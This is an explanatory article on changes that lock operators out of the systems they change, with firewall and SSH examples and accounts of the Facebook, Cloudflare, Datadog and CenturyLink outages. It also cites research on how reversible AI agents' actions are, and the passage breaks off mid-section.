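# Infrastructure fixes that cut off the access needed to undo them

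## What makes an action lock out the people who could reverse it?

A self-locking action is a change to a computer system that can be reversed, but that leaves whoever made it without a usable way to reverse it, a state called a lockout. Lockouts happen to people who manage machines remotely. They range from the owner of one rented server losing the ability to log in to Facebook's outage in October 2021, when the site vanished from the internet and its engineers could not reach their own data centres remotely. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and issues the commands, can also make such changes, since they now have write access to live systems.

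### One closed port

For example, an administrator might rent a server in a distant data centre and work on it through SSH (Secure Shell), which gives her a command line over an encrypted connection. Traffic reaches the server at numbered ports, roughly one per service, and SSH normally uses port 22. The server runs a firewall, software that checks arriving traffic against a list of rules and lets it in or drops it.

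While tidying a server's firewall rules, an administrator closes port 22, which she uses for SSH. She does this with ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, by running `ufw deny 22/tcp`. The server keeps running and its website keeps serving pages. Running `ufw allow 22/tcp` would undo the change, but she runs her commands through SSH. Once her current session ends, the firewall drops every attempt to open another, so she can no longer undo the change over SSH.

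She could get the same result without mentioning port 22, just by switching on the firewall. According to Debian's manual page *ufw* (2023), the firewall is off when first installed, and its default policy is to deny incoming traffic, so it drops whatever no rule expressly allows. The tool asks for confirmation when someone switches it on over SSH, but the `--force` option skips the question.

*How to Configure a Firewall Without Locking Yourself Out*, a help page from the hosting company Ahosting, says of such lockouts, "Everybody does this once." The way back in is the provider's console, which connects to the machine's own screen and keyboard without going through the server's network.

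### What it takes to reach a setting

Closing a port to shut a security hole is a remediation, a change meant to repair a fault or remove a weakness. An undo is any series of steps that puts the changed setting back. To run an undo, an operator needs an access path, which is everything required to reach and change the setting: a network route, an open port, a name lookup, a login, permission to make the change and a working tool to make it with. If any of these is missing, she can't use the path.

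The route is the link that people outside networking rarely think about. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which find one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Martinho and Strickx, two engineers at the network company Cloudflare, explain in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that each network announces to the others which blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and routers everywhere build their lists of routes from these announcements. If a network withdraws an announcement, the machines at those addresses keep running, but traffic from other networks can no longer reach them.

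DNS, the Domain Name System, turns a name such as facebook.com into a numeric address. It runs on servers that need routes of their own. Martinho and Strickx observed that some of Facebook's addresses kept their routes during the outage. Those addresses were of little use because the company's DNS servers had lost their routes.

To log in, she needs a credential, which can be a password, a cryptographic key, or a token (a string that a login service issues and that usually expires after a set time). The credential establishes who she is, and permissions determine what she may change, so she can log in and still lack permission to run the undo.

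The tool needed for a repair is the easiest requirement to forget. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's source code, keeps its own code on github.com, so an outage would cut engineers off from the code they need to repair the site. It therefore maintains a mirror of the code, along with ready-built copies for going back to an earlier version. *How GitHub uses eBPF to improve deployment safety* describes a harder, hypothetical case in which a database failure stops github.com from serving software downloads, and engineers must run a repair script on each database machine. The script fails if it begins by downloading a tool from GitHub. It may also fail if the tool is already on the disk but checks GitHub for updates when it starts, or if the script calls another internal service that downloads from GitHub. In all three cases the engineers still have a network route to the machines, a login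 and permission to make the repair. In GitHub's experience, many such dependencies come to light only during an incident.

An in-band access path, such as SSH in the example, runs over the same network or services that the operator is using it to change. An out-of-band path, such as the provider's console, is meant to work when that network does not. Intel's *What Is Out-of-Band Management (OOBM)?* makes the same distinction for office computers, between managing them over the corporate network and over any separate channel.

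In-band management is circular because it depends on the same network it configures. *Using an Autonomic Control Plane for Stable Connectivity* (Eckert and Behringer, 2018), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes the problem. An operator can configure a distant device only after configuring every device on the way to it, so networks grow outward in rings from the operations centre. Any later change to routing, addressing or security policy must keep the distant devices connected at each intermediate step, and management work can "easily but unintentionally break the connectivity required for its own operations."

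From the late 1990s, large network providers avoided this circular dependency by building a second, physically separate network just for management. Eckert and Behringer add that smaller providers and most enterprises cannot justify the expense. Cheaper arrangements exist. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) counts anything from a virtual tunnel over the ordinary cables to dedicated equipment as out-of-band. The label "out-of-band" on a network diagram can therefore mean quite different degrees of independence from the ordinary network.

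### The definition

An undo is a series of steps that would restore the original setting if someone ran it after the action. An action is self-locking for an actor when at least one undo exists, but none of the access paths the actor can use after the action can carry out any undo.

Having several paths does not protect $X$ if one action can break them all, either at a link they share or at several links at once. The administrator may be able to connect from her laptop at home and from a workstation in the office, but both connections go through port 22, so one rule blocks both.

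The administrator can also easily check the wrong state. If she tests `ufw allow 22/tcp` before she acts, it will work because she is running it in $s$, but she needs to be able to run it in $s'$.

Most formal accounts of reversal don't consider who would carry it out. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites the classical definition from automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of steps restores the previous state. Closing port 22 meets this definition because the port can be reopened, even if the person who closed it can no longer log in to do so. The program described in the paper searches for such a sequence before it lets an AI agent act, and the paper calls the result a hypothesis about recovery, not a guarantee.

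In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) grade the actions of AI agents by what the "principal", the party whose authority is in question, could restore afterwards. They conclude that having an undo command is not enough reason to let an agent act alone.

### Whose lockout, how bad, and from when

Since the definition names an actor, a lockout is always a lockout of somebody. A customer of the hosting company Linode wrote in a forum post, *Locked out after ufw enabled*, that he could not get in "except for Lish", Linode's console. When he switched the firewall off, SSH worked again. He had lost one path and kept another. (The firewall's own listing showed port 22 as open to everyone, so reading the rules would not have revealed the problem.)

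Another post, *Enabled firewall now no SSH access* (2014), describes a worse case. The poster had a dedicated server, no physical access to it and little experience of Linux. His provider could still reach the machine and started it in recovery mode but offered no further help, and he did not know where to begin. An AI agent that has only an SSH login may depend in much the same way on a human colleague who has the console. An action can also lock out a colleague while leaving the actor's own access intact, in which case it is not self-locking.

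These cases also differ in how bad the lockout was. A natural measure is the smallest $c(p)$ among the surviving paths, where $c(p)$ is the time and resources needed to get an undo carried out over path $p$. The surviving paths include those that belong to other people whom the actor can ask for help. This measure is more informative than a yes or no, because the plain definition doesn't specify how hard a path can be to use and still count as "usable". People could disagree, for example, about a console that takes a day to get into. The degree of lockout also depends on preparation. Ahosting advises customers to find the console and test the login before anything goes wrong, since someone who has to hunt for it while locked out, and perhaps reset a password, can spend an evening on a problem that should take five minutes.

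Cloudflare's outage of 21 June 2022 falls in the middle of the scale. Cloudflare (2022) reported that a change to its BGP announcement policies reordered their terms, which withdrew a critical group of addresses. Its engineers then had "added difficulty" in reaching the affected sites to revert the change. They regained control using backup procedures for such an event, according to the trade news site ChannelLife.

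Silicon UK's *Cloudflare Outage Downs Hundreds Of Websites* reports, using Cloudflare's times, that the outage began at 06:27 UTC, the first data centre came back at 06:58 and the last of the 19 by 07:42. The outage lasted 75 minutes, but the figures do not separate the delay caused by lost access from the time diagnosis would have taken anyway. Facebook's engineers lost both their normal and out-of-band access and had to send people to the data centres. Martinho and Strickx measured about five and a half hours before Facebook's domain name resolved again.

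A lockout can begin later than the action that causes it. Firewalls commonly let open connections continue, so an administrator who blocks port 22 may notice nothing at first. Sources disagree about how common this is. Debian's manual page warns that enabling ufw may drop existing SSH connections. Doug Smythies, commenting on an Ubuntu bug report titled *unlcear if ufw can be enabled on remote servers before allowing ssh*, thought that warning was misleading because the open session continues and only new ones fail until someone adds a rule allowing them. Ahosting says that open sessions frequently survive but that nobody should count on it.

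A session that survives the change can still be used to undo it, but it also makes everything seem fine. The newcomer with the dedicated server discovered his mistake only at the next restart. Quite possibly the firewall had been refusing new logins since he switched it on, and the restart just ended the session that had hidden this.

A restart may restore access if the lockout came from rules entered with iptables, a lower-level firewall tool, because those rules disappear unless the administrator has saved them. By contrast, `ufw enable` also sets the firewall to start with the machine. When an administrator removes an account's right to log in, the lockout may also be delayed, because a token issued earlier often stays valid until it expires. The actor may go on working for an hour with access that he can no longer renew.

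### Two failures that look similar

Deleting the only copy of a database does not meet the first half of the definition, because it cannot be undone even with full access to the machine. Backups protect against this kind of loss and console access protects against lockout, so neither can replace the other.

In the other failure, the actor can still run an undo, but it comes too late. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work with little supervision, gives two examples. Putting a file back does not retract a software release that already contains it, and cancelling an agent's tool call does not remove data that the call has copied. The paper recommends describing an undo by the consequences it reverses, not only by the command it runs.

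Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration, and each of these failures breaks a different one. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, a requirement that deletion without a copy breaks. The principal must be able to write that state back without another person's help, which a lockout prevents. Finally, no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

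Their scale runs from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). It places lost access and lost credentials at R3, "hard to recover", and disclosure and unrecoverable destruction at R4. These grades are judgments. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools with AI assistance, his ratings matched the draft grades in 75 of the 148 cases he rated. The pair's experiments covered files, databases and browser drafts, but not revoked access.

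One of those experiments bears indirectly on lockouts. The researchers had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a separate paragraph, and then restored the whole file from a saved copy. In all four versions, this erased the second writer's work. A lockout gives other people time to build on the faulty state, so an undo that would have been harmless in the first minute may cause new damage by the time someone regains access.

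### Maintenance and repair

The definition applies whatever the actor's reason for making the change, and several of the best-known lockouts did not begin as repairs. Facebook (2021) reports in *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* that its outage began during routine maintenance. Cloudflare's change was part of a long-running project to make its busiest sites more resilient. An engineer who withdraws a route to fix something loses the same link as one who withdraws it by accident during an upgrade.

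Remediations carry a particular risk because so many of them take access away: closing a port, revoking a credential, cutting a suspect machine off from the network. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an automated system for responding to attacks that may carry out only reversible measures on its own, such as severing a live session, and must attach a one-click reversal script to each. That rule alone would allow the system to quarantine a network's only DNS server, or the machine that checks everyone's logins, because each quarantine has an obvious reversal. The system therefore tries every measure on a simulated copy of the network first, to catch these mistakes. Whoever had to run the reversal script would also need name lookup and login to get access.

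## What happened at Facebook on 4 October 2021?

Facebook (2021), which renamed itself Meta later that month, blamed the outage on a faulty configuration change in a short statement that evening. It updated the statement the next day to rule out malicious activity. Santosh Janardhan, its vice president of infrastructure, published a fuller account on 5 October, and most of what outsiders know about events inside the company comes from him. Other companies could see only Facebook's routes and traffic, but they recorded both to the minute.

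### The command and the audit tool

Facebook's largest data centres each held millions of machines, and smaller facilities connected them to the public internet. When someone opened the app, the request went to the nearest small facility, then crossed Facebook's private network, called the backbone, to a large data centre. The response came back the same way. The backbone consisted of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable, with routers directing the traffic.

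Engineers often took part of the backbone out of service to mend a cable, add capacity or update a router. During one of these jobs, according to Facebook, someone issued a command to check how much backbone capacity was available worldwide. The command took down every connection in the backbone. An audit tool should have stopped it but failed to because of a bug.

Janardhan did not say why a command for assessing capacity could disconnect anything, but the title of two later talks gives a hint. He spoke about the outage in August 2022, according to the agenda published by @Scale (2022), an engineering conference series, and Richard (2022) gave a talk with the same title, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, that October. Engineers drain a router by moving traffic off it before they work on it. If the title is literal, the cables were probably sound and the command had put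 every router into its maintenance state at once. In that case, restoring the routers' settings would have reversed the disconnection at any point, even in the first minute.

### Why the DNS servers disappeared

The backbone failure caused the DNS servers in Facebook's smaller facilities to withdraw the BGP announcements of their own addresses. Facebook had set them to do this automatically whenever they could not reach the data centres, because that normally indicates a bad network connection.

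This rule is sensible when only one site fails. If a site loses its connection and stops announcing, routers elsewhere send DNS queries to another working site, and users are unlikely to notice. But a server that can't reach the data centres can't tell from that alone whether only its own site is cut off or all of them are. On 4 October all the sites lost their backbone connection at the same time, so they all stopped announcing. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody on the internet could reach them.

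Exempting the last remaining site is hard because a central system would have to count the healthy sites and keep one of them up. All the sites would then depend on that system, and its failure could affect them all.

*Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* (2021), a network engineer's critique, describes what seemed from the outside to be a circular dependency between DNS and BGP. A wider circular dependency mattered more for the repair. The DNS servers stayed reachable only while they could contact the data centres, and many of the tools engineers would have used to reconnect the data centres needed DNS.

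### The outage as outsiders measured it

Madory (2021), in *Facebook’s historic outage, explained*, used traffic and routing data from the monitoring company Kentik. Medina (2021), in *Facebook Outage Analysis*, used tests that ThousandEyes, another monitoring company, runs against popular sites. With the Cloudflare engineers' log, they give this sequence, in UTC:

| Time | What happened | Observer |
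|---|---|---|
| 15:39 | Traffic from Facebook's services drops and a DNS route disappears | Madory |
| 15:40 | Routing changes from Facebook peak | Martinho and Strickx |
| about 15:50 | facebook.com stops resolving on Cloudflare's public DNS service | Martinho and Strickx |
| 15:58 | Cloudflare's engineers notice that the DNS routes have gone | Martinho and Strickx |
| 21:00 | The DNS route returns | Madory |
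| 21:17 | Renewed routing activity peaks | Martinho and Strickx |
| 21:20 | facebook.com resolves again on Cloudflare's service | Martinho and Strickx |

The 15:58 entry marks when Cloudflare noticed the withdrawal, about 19 minutes after it happened. The domain name also took some minutes to stop working everywhere. Medina estimated that some internet providers would have seen the route changes almost at once and others up to ten minutes later. DNS services also keep a copy of each answer for a set time, but Facebook had chosen short times, so the copies soon expired.

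Accounts differ on when the outage ended. In her write-up of 5 October, Medina wrote that DNS started to return around 22:20 and the incident was over by 22:45, which makes the outage more than seven hours long. In a note on the day of the outage, she wrote that DNS was fully restored by about 21:30, in line with Cloudflare. The 22:20 time is exactly an hour after Cloudflare's, so it may be a time zone error. Meta put the length at approximately six hours in the abstract of Richard's talk.

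Medina also counted the missing routes. In the routing table of Cogent, a large internet carrier, Facebook had 309 blocks of addresses at 12:00 and 259 at 16:00. About five-sixths of the routes stayed in place, and all but one of the blocks she listed as missing covered DNS servers. This fits an automatic rule that applied only to DNS better than it fits the idea that someone had withdrawn Facebook's whole network from the internet.

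Some of what she saw is missing from Facebook's account. At 15:39 Facebook withdrew hundreds of routes and restored almost all of them immediately. One route for facebook.com kept appearing and disappearing for the rest of the outage.

### Backbone loss and route withdrawal

Facebook said its engineers faced two obstacles. They could not access the data centres by their normal means because the loss of the backbone had taken down the data centres' networks. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages had also stopped working, because the route withdrawal had made DNS unreachable.

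If the DNS servers had kept their routes, people's phones would have found an address for facebook.com, but the site would have stayed down because the small facilities could not have fetched anything from the large data centres. The engineers could still have used the tools that depended on DNS, which might have sped up the repair.

Moving the DNS records to an outside company during the outage would not have been a quick fix either. Other DNS services keep their list of facebook.com's DNS servers for two days, so Medina estimated that some users might have waited that long for the change to reach them. Amazon had spread its DNS records across two outside providers before the outage.

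Some independent evidence suggests that the backbone failed first. ThousandEyes' tests recorded connection errors around the world just before DNS failed and again after it returned. Medina noted on 6 October that this matched Facebook's account. The earlier errors are better evidence because, as she had pointed out, overloaded servers could have caused the later ones. A route covering two of Facebook's four DNS server addresses also stayed up throughout, but traffic that followed it stopped at the edge of Facebook's network. This could mean that the internal network was broken, or only that Facebook had never set up that route to carry DNS traffic.

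Early reports often started with the routes because outsiders could see them. That day, Krebs on Security (2021) reported Madory's observation that someone at Facebook had "caused an update to be made" to its BGP records. According to Facebook's later account, nobody deliberately changed those records, and the DNS servers withdrew their routes automatically. Ullrich (2021), in *Facebook Outage*, also recognised that day that the DNS errors were a symptom of missing routes, but he did not yet know about the backbone failure that caused them to disappear.

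Mistakes in later retellings are harder to excuse. Geoff Huston's opinion piece, APNIC's *Learning from Facebook’s mistakes* (2021), reverses the order of events. It has the names disappearing from the internet along with Facebook's internal control tools, and the data centres having trouble exchanging traffic only afterwards. Huston was working from the short first statement and later added a link to Janardhan's account in a comment. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the costs of software failure, describes the command correctly but puts the outage under the heading "Facebook DNS Table Update Failure". Facebook's account includes no DNS table update. A reader who trusted the heading would look for the fault in the DNS servers, which did what Facebook had configured them to do.

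### Getting back in

Because both the normal and the out-of-band paths were down, Facebook sent engineers to the data centres to find the fault and restart the systems. Facebook attributes much of the delay to its own security. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers and other hardware are designed to be hard to modify even with physical access. Engineers could confirm the fault and restore the backbone only after staff had activated the "secure access protocols" needed to enter the buildings and work on the machines, which took extra time.

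Facebook's engineers may have had a good idea of the cause much earlier. One attendee's notes on Richard's talk, *SREcon EMEA 2022* (2022), record that the engineer who ran the command came forward when the outage started and said it might be responsible. If that is right, the company spent much of the next five hours trying to reach equipment on which it could check this. The notes are second-hand and give no times.

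Accounts differ on whether the outage disabled door access. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* reports that employees' digital badges stopped working and locked them out of their offices, but Huston called a similar claim on Twitter "fanciful". Both claims concern offices. The attendee's notes report that door access at the data centres failed too, because the system behind it could not reach the central network. Facebook's written account mentions only that the data centres are hard to get into.

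There is even less evidence for the rumour that someone cut open a server cage with an angle grinder. Chapman (2021), in *FB Outage AAR I*, a post to a mailing list about outages, thought it "probably true, at least in one of the datacenters". He based this on Janardhan's remark that the hardware is difficult to modify, but locked-down software or an ordinary slow procedure would fit that remark equally well.

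### The restart, and what the drills had covered

After the backbone was restored, bringing the services back was still risky. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts during the outage. Facebook worried that if all the traffic returned at once, the sudden jump in power demand could endanger electrical systems, and the surge in traffic could crash the services again. According to Martinho and Strickx, apps and users retried so persistently during the outage that DNS services worldwide were handling 30 times their usual number of queries. Madory saw network delays to WhatsApp rise sharply as it came back.

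Facebook's caches, which are fast stores of recently used data that reduce the load on its databases, were also a concern. They had gone cold after hours without traffic, meaning much of their data was no longer useful, so the same number of users put more load on the rest of the system. According to the attendee's notes, Facebook reduced the load as it brought traffic back by using switches it had built during the Covid-19 pandemic to turn its services down in steps.

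Engineers had practised much of this in "storm" exercises, in which Facebook took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to test the systems involved, but they had never simulated the loss of the global backbone. Janardhan credited the storms with giving his engineers the confidence to manage the rising load, and services came back without further widespread failures.

A regional storm leaves the rest of the company's network working, so engineers can still log in from elsewhere and use their usual tools. The storms had therefore prepared them to switch systems back on, but much less to work without remote access. According to *SREcon EMEA 2022*, the company had never anticipated losing access to all its data centres at once. Janardhan promised to look for ways to simulate such an event, and *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's later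 drills with recovery tools.

### What Facebook left unexplained

The largest gap is the failure of the out-of-band network, which Janardhan's account covers in half a sentence: "Our primary and out-of-band network access was down". Operators noticed immediately. In the discussion that Chapman joined, one participant joked that somebody didn't know what "out-of-band" means. Another guessed that the engineers had no list of numeric addresses for the out-of-band equipment and were relying on DNS to supply them. The next day, on another list, Slabbert (2021) asked in *Better description of what happened* how much the out-of-band network depended on the production one, and wrote that "specifics are scarce".

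The attendee's notes on Richard's talk support the guess. According to them, out-of-band access failed because it relied on some domains being online, and those domains had become unreachable along with the DNS servers. If so, the backbone command cut off the engineers' normal access, and the automatic route withdrawal then cut off their emergency access. Without the withdrawal, Facebook might still have had a bad outage, but one that engineers could fix remotely. One listener's summary is thin evidence for this, and the out-of-band network may have depended on production in other ways that nobody has described.

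When David Geer asked about the audit tool for Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, a Facebook spokesman said that there was "nothing further to share" beyond Janardhan's post. The attendee's notes mention an audience question about the company's decision to let the checker "fail open", which means letting commands through when the checker itself breaks down, rather than blocking them. The question suggests that the tool may have failed to reach a verdict on the command, rather than examining it and passing it as safe. The notes do not record enough of the answer to settle this, and the attendee adds that the talk did not adequately cover what caused the draining.

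Facebook also never broke down the five hours and 21 minutes between the loss of the DNS route at 15:39 and its return at 21:00. That time had to cover diagnosis, travel, getting through the doors, getting into the routers and the repair itself, and Janardhan gave no duration for any of them.

### Was the hardening worth it?

Janardhan acknowledged that measures against intruders had slowed the recovery from what he called "an error of our own making". He argued that the tradeoff was still worthwhile, because the measures greatly improve security every day and such an event should be rare.

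The argument for accepting a slower recovery in exchange for tighter security is reasonable. Facebook held the private messages and photographs of billions of people, and somebody who could walk into a data centre and alter its routers might do far more lasting harm than an outage. Making access easier for engineers in an emergency might also make it easier for intruders. But Facebook did not publish a breakdown of the recovery time, so outsiders can't tell whether the hardening added twenty minutes or three hours, or judge whether the trade was worthwhile.

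Few of the published critics called for weaker physical security. Fred Cohen, a security researcher, told Communications of the ACM that "no single act should have this level of consequence", and blamed poor change control and missing fail-safes. He said the audit tool needed a further safeguard because all tools have bugs. Johnny Young, a former IBM security expert, said that, taking Janardhan's account at face value, an attacker inside Facebook's network could have taken all of it down with a single router command. The locks on the buildings would have slowed the engineers trying to repair the damage without stopping that attacker.

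Writing for APNIC, Huston advised running the command and control systems separately from the service itself, with their own infrastructure, routes and DNS domains, which he was sure Facebook could afford. His advice exposes a weakness in Janardhan's defence, because hardened buildings slow a recovery only if somebody has to go there. With one remote path still working, Facebook could have kept the same locks and routers and lost very little time to them on 4 October. The outage is therefore better evidence against the remote paths than against the hardening. Separate paths have their own costs and weaknesses, and each is another way in that someone must guard.

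Huston also wrote that Facebook may have deliberately chosen speed over resilience, but that its users, advertisers and shareholders had not necessarily made the same choice. Madory put the loss at more than 1.2 trillion person-minutes, a figure that counts all of Facebook's claimed 3.5 billion users as cut off for the whole outage, even those who were asleep. The loss was more concrete for people who used WhatsApp instead of text messages. Madory's family had recently lived in Spain, where the children's school and sports teams sent all their messages through WhatsApp.

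## How can a firewall rule or routing change cut off the connection it was made through?

Facebook never published the command that disconnected its backbone, so outsiders cannot follow that failure step by step. They can follow a similar failure on a single Linux server, because the firewall is a short list of rules that anyone with access can print and read.

### How a firewall reads its rules

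Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that each carry the sender's address, the recipient's address and, usually, port numbers. Linux checks every arriving packet against a list of rules called the INPUT chain, starting at the top. It stops at the first matching rule that accepts or drops the packet. If no rule matches, Linux follows the chain's default policy, which is either to accept or to drop the packet.

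The order of the rules therefore matters as much as their content. Suppose an administrator has a rule that accepts SSH on port 22, but an earlier rule drops everything from a range of addresses that includes her own. Her packets never reach the accept rule. *Fixing Network/Firewall Lockouts*, a help page from the hosting company SERVER4YOU, lists rules that block the administrator's own address among the most common reasons for losing access to a server.

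Rule order can also disable a blocking rule. Ahosting recommends a rule that accepts port 22 and, further down the same help page, a rule that drops anyone who opens too many SSH connections in a minute. Both commands use `-A`, which adds a rule to the end of the list. If someone runs them in the order shown, the limit never takes effect, because the first rule has already accepted every packet the second would have dropped. The firewall counts the packets that match each rule, so a count of zero for the second rule on a busy server is a sign of this problem.

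VPSDime's *Commands to allow SSH access in common firewalls*, another hosting company's help page, attributes most lockouts to the default policy. Under default deny, SSH is blocked when no rule allows it, so someone looking through the list for a rule that blocks it won't find one. A rule that accepts port 22 may look right, but it won't restore access if the SSH server listens on port 2222.

### The same commands in two orders

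Suppose the list is empty, the default policy is to accept, and the administrator wants default deny. She can get there with three commands:

```
iptables -A INPUT -p tcp --dport 22 -j ACCEPT
iptables -A INPUT -m conntrack --ctstate ESTABLISHED,RELATED -j ACCEPT
iptables -P INPUT DROP
```

The first command accepts packets addressed to port 22. The second accepts packets that belong to existing connections. The third changes the default policy to drop. She can type them all over SSH in this order because the list already contains a rule that matches her packets when the policy changes.

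If she types the third command first, it takes effect at once. The list is empty, so the firewall drops every packet from her laptop, and the other two commands never reach the server. All three commands are correct and would have produced the same firewall if they had all run. She loses access in the intermediate state, which is the danger that Eckert and Behringer described for whole networks.

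Running the commands from a script on the server usually avoids this, even in the unsafe order. The server runs each line without waiting for her, so her session freezes for a fraction of a second and her computer resends any lost data. She can still be locked out if the script stops at an error after changing the policy but before adding the SSH rule. `iptables-restore` removes the intermediate state by loading a complete list of rules in one step, but that list can still lack a rule for SSH.

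### Why deleting every rule can lock the door

The command `iptables -F` (for "flush") deletes all the rules but leaves the default policy in place. People may be tempted to run it on a misbehaving firewall to remove its restrictions, which works if the default policy is to accept traffic. If the policy is to drop traffic, the rules were the only thing letting anyone in, so flushing them shuts everybody out, including the person who typed the command.

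The safe order is to set the policy back to accept with `iptables -P INPUT ACCEPT` and then flush the rules. VPSDime puts the flush first, with both commands on one line, but tells customers to run them from the provider's console, where the firewall can't interrupt them. The line should also work over SSH, because the server receives the whole line before running the first command. If the commands were entered separately over SSH in that order, the second would never reach the server.

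### Why a working terminal proves little

Linux can use connection tracking to keep a table of current connections, with the addresses and ports at both ends of each. A packet counts as "new" if it opens a connection, and as "established" if it belongs to a connection in the table that has already had traffic in both directions. Most firewalls accept established packets near the top of their rule list so that replies to the server's own requests can get in. Without that rule, Ahosting notes, a default-deny server can't download its updates.

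The same rule keeps an administrator's open session alive after she has blocked port 22, and it probably explains why people disagree about whether open sessions survive a firewall change. The outcome depends on which rules remain:

| Rules in the list, with a default policy of drop | Open SSH session | New SSH login |
|---|---|---|
| None | Freezes | Fails |
| Accept established connections | Continues | Fails |
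| Accept port 22 | Continues | Works |
| Accept both | Continues | Works |

If the firewall accepts only established connections, the administrator's current session keeps working, but she can't open a new one. She may not notice the lockout until that session ends, which can happen when the server restarts, her laptop goes to sleep, or her home connection gets a new address.

VPSDime and Ahosting both advise opening a new connection from a second terminal while keeping the first one open. If the new login fails, she can use the old session to repair the rules. This is a good test, but it can give a false pass. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, can be set to send new sessions through a connection that is already open. With that setting on, her second login uses the old connection and succeeds even if the firewall blocks new ones.

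She can also test from the wrong place. Firewalls normally accept traffic that a machine sends to itself, so a check run on the server shows that the SSH service is working but doesn't test whether the firewall allows outside connections. A successful login over IPv6, the newer form of internet address, doesn't mean that IPv4 works, because iptables keeps a separate list of rules for each.

Repeated testing can also lock an administrator out. When Ahosting's connection limit is placed above the accept rule, where it takes effect, it drops the fourth new connection that an address makes within a minute. Further attempts count too, so an administrator who keeps retrying stays locked out until she stops for a minute.

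### The running list and the saved list

A restart discards unsaved firewall changes. Ahosting therefore advises saving rules only after testing them, so that restarting remains a way back in. But an administrator who forgets to save a rule she needs may not notice the mistake, because the server works normally until it restarts, which may be months later and triggered by somebody else. This can easily happen after a successful repair. A locked-out administrator gets in through the console, adds the missing SSH rule with `iptables`, checks that she can log in over SSH, and forgets to save. The next restart loads the old rules and locks her out again.

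In firewalld, another Linux firewall tool, the `--permanent` option changes only the saved rules, which take effect when she reloads the firewall. If she uses it and tests a login before reloading, she is testing the old rules.

### Restarting the login service

The SSH service can lock an administrator out even when the firewall is correct. The program that accepts SSH logins, `sshd`, reads its configuration file when it starts. If she makes a typing error in the file and restarts the service, the old `sshd` stops and the new one fails to start. Her own session usually continues, because a separate process handles each login. New connections are refused immediately, whereas a firewall that drops packets makes them hang until they time out.

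The command `sshd -t` checks the file for errors without starting the service. On Debian, reloading the service runs this check first and leaves the old `sshd` running if the file is faulty, so reloading is safer than restarting. But a file that passes the check may still turn off password logins before she has installed a key, move SSH to a port that the firewall blocks, or omit her from the list of permitted users. Only a new login would reveal those mistakes.

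### Datadog, March 2023: an update deletes the routing rules

Linux also uses numbered rules to decide where to send packets. It checks them in order, starting with the lowest number, until one yields a route. On 8 March 2023 an automatic update deleted these rules on tens of thousands of machines at Datadog, which monitors other companies' computer systems.

Bernaille (2023), in *2023-03-08 incident*, traced the incident to two programs that managed the same list of routing rules. One was systemd-networkd, which manages network settings on many Linux machines. Since a change in December 2020, it had deleted any routing rules it did not recognise whenever it started. The other was Cilium, which Datadog used to connect its containers (isolated programs that share a machine).

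Linux normally has a routing rule, numbered 0, that makes a machine keep packets addressed to itself. Cilium replaced it with an identical rule numbered 100 so that its own rules could come first. Datadog's setup did not need this change, but Cilium had no option to disable it. When systemd-networkd restarted, it deleted rule 100, which it did not recognise, and did not restore rule 0. The machine could still send packets, but when a reply arrived, it no longer treated the address as its own and sent the packet back out to the network, where the cloud provider discarded it. Connection tracking could not have kept an open session working, because the firewall's accept rules have no effect on packets that the machine is sending elsewhere.

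The restart came from a security patch. Ubuntu, the version of Linux that Datadog used, installs such patches automatically between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC by default. Datadog did not rely on these automatic patches but had never switched them off. It normally released changes one region at a time, with a week to a month between steps. Its regions ran on three cloud providers and had no direct connections to one another, but the patch window was the same in all of them, so five regions failed within the same hour.

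Testing had not revealed the fault because it appeared only when systemd-networkd restarted on a machine already in use. According to *2023-03-08 Incident* (Lê-Quôc, 2023), systemd-networkd always starts before Cilium adds its rules when a machine boots, so it has no Cilium rules to delete. For the same reason, restarting the whole machine repaired the fault.

Bernaille put the loss at more than 60 percent of Datadog's instances (rented virtual machines). In a later retrospective, Datadog put it at 50 to 60 percent of the machines running its containers. The affected regions included those that hosted its automation tools.

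Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure left the disconnected machines running. Datadog could restart them through the providers' own control systems, which didn't depend on the machines' networking, and their disks were intact. Amazon's cloud automatically terminated machines that failed its health checks and started new ones. By 08:00 it had replaced about 60 percent of the machines in Datadog's Amazon region. That brought web services back quickly, and Datadog's engineers at first thought the Google and Azure regions were in worse shape. They later realised that Amazon's region was much harder to recover, because terminating the machines had destroyed their local data. Datadog could reconstruct that data only by reprocessing it or restoring backups.

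Lê-Quôc reported that web access returned at 09:13, the first major service was working by 16:44, and all services were running by 08:58 the next day. Filling in the historical data took until 10 March. Between 450 and 750 people worked on the recovery at any time. Regaining control of individual machines was probably a small part of the recovery, since a restart was enough. Most of the work was rebuilding services in the right order after losing so many machines at once. Datadog has since disabled the automatic patches and set systemd-networkd to leave unfamiliar rules alone.

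### CenturyLink, August 2020: a filter that blocked its own carrier

On 30 August 2020, much of CenturyLink's network, one of the largest carrying traffic between other networks, stopped working for about five hours. CenturyLink blamed a rule sent through Flowspec, a system for distributing firewall rules over BGP. *Dissemination of Flow Specification Rules*, by Loibl, Hares and colleagues, defines the current standard, under which routers pass each other descriptions of traffic together with an action, such as discarding it. An operator under attack can use Flowspec to block the attacking traffic on hundreds of routers within seconds.

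Two routers exchange BGP messages over a lasting connection, called a session, that uses port 179. Prince (2020), Cloudflare's chief executive, showed in *August 30th 2020* that a Flowspec rule a few lines long, discarding all traffic to that port, would have blocked BGP across the network. He stressed that he did not know what CenturyLink's actual rule contained.

Medina and Kesavan's *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis* summarises the further details CenturyLink later gave its customers. A customer had asked CenturyLink to block traffic from one address, but the rule went out with wildcards, which match anything, in place of that address. Routers that applied the rule lost their BGP sessions.

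The rule then seems to have produced a loop:

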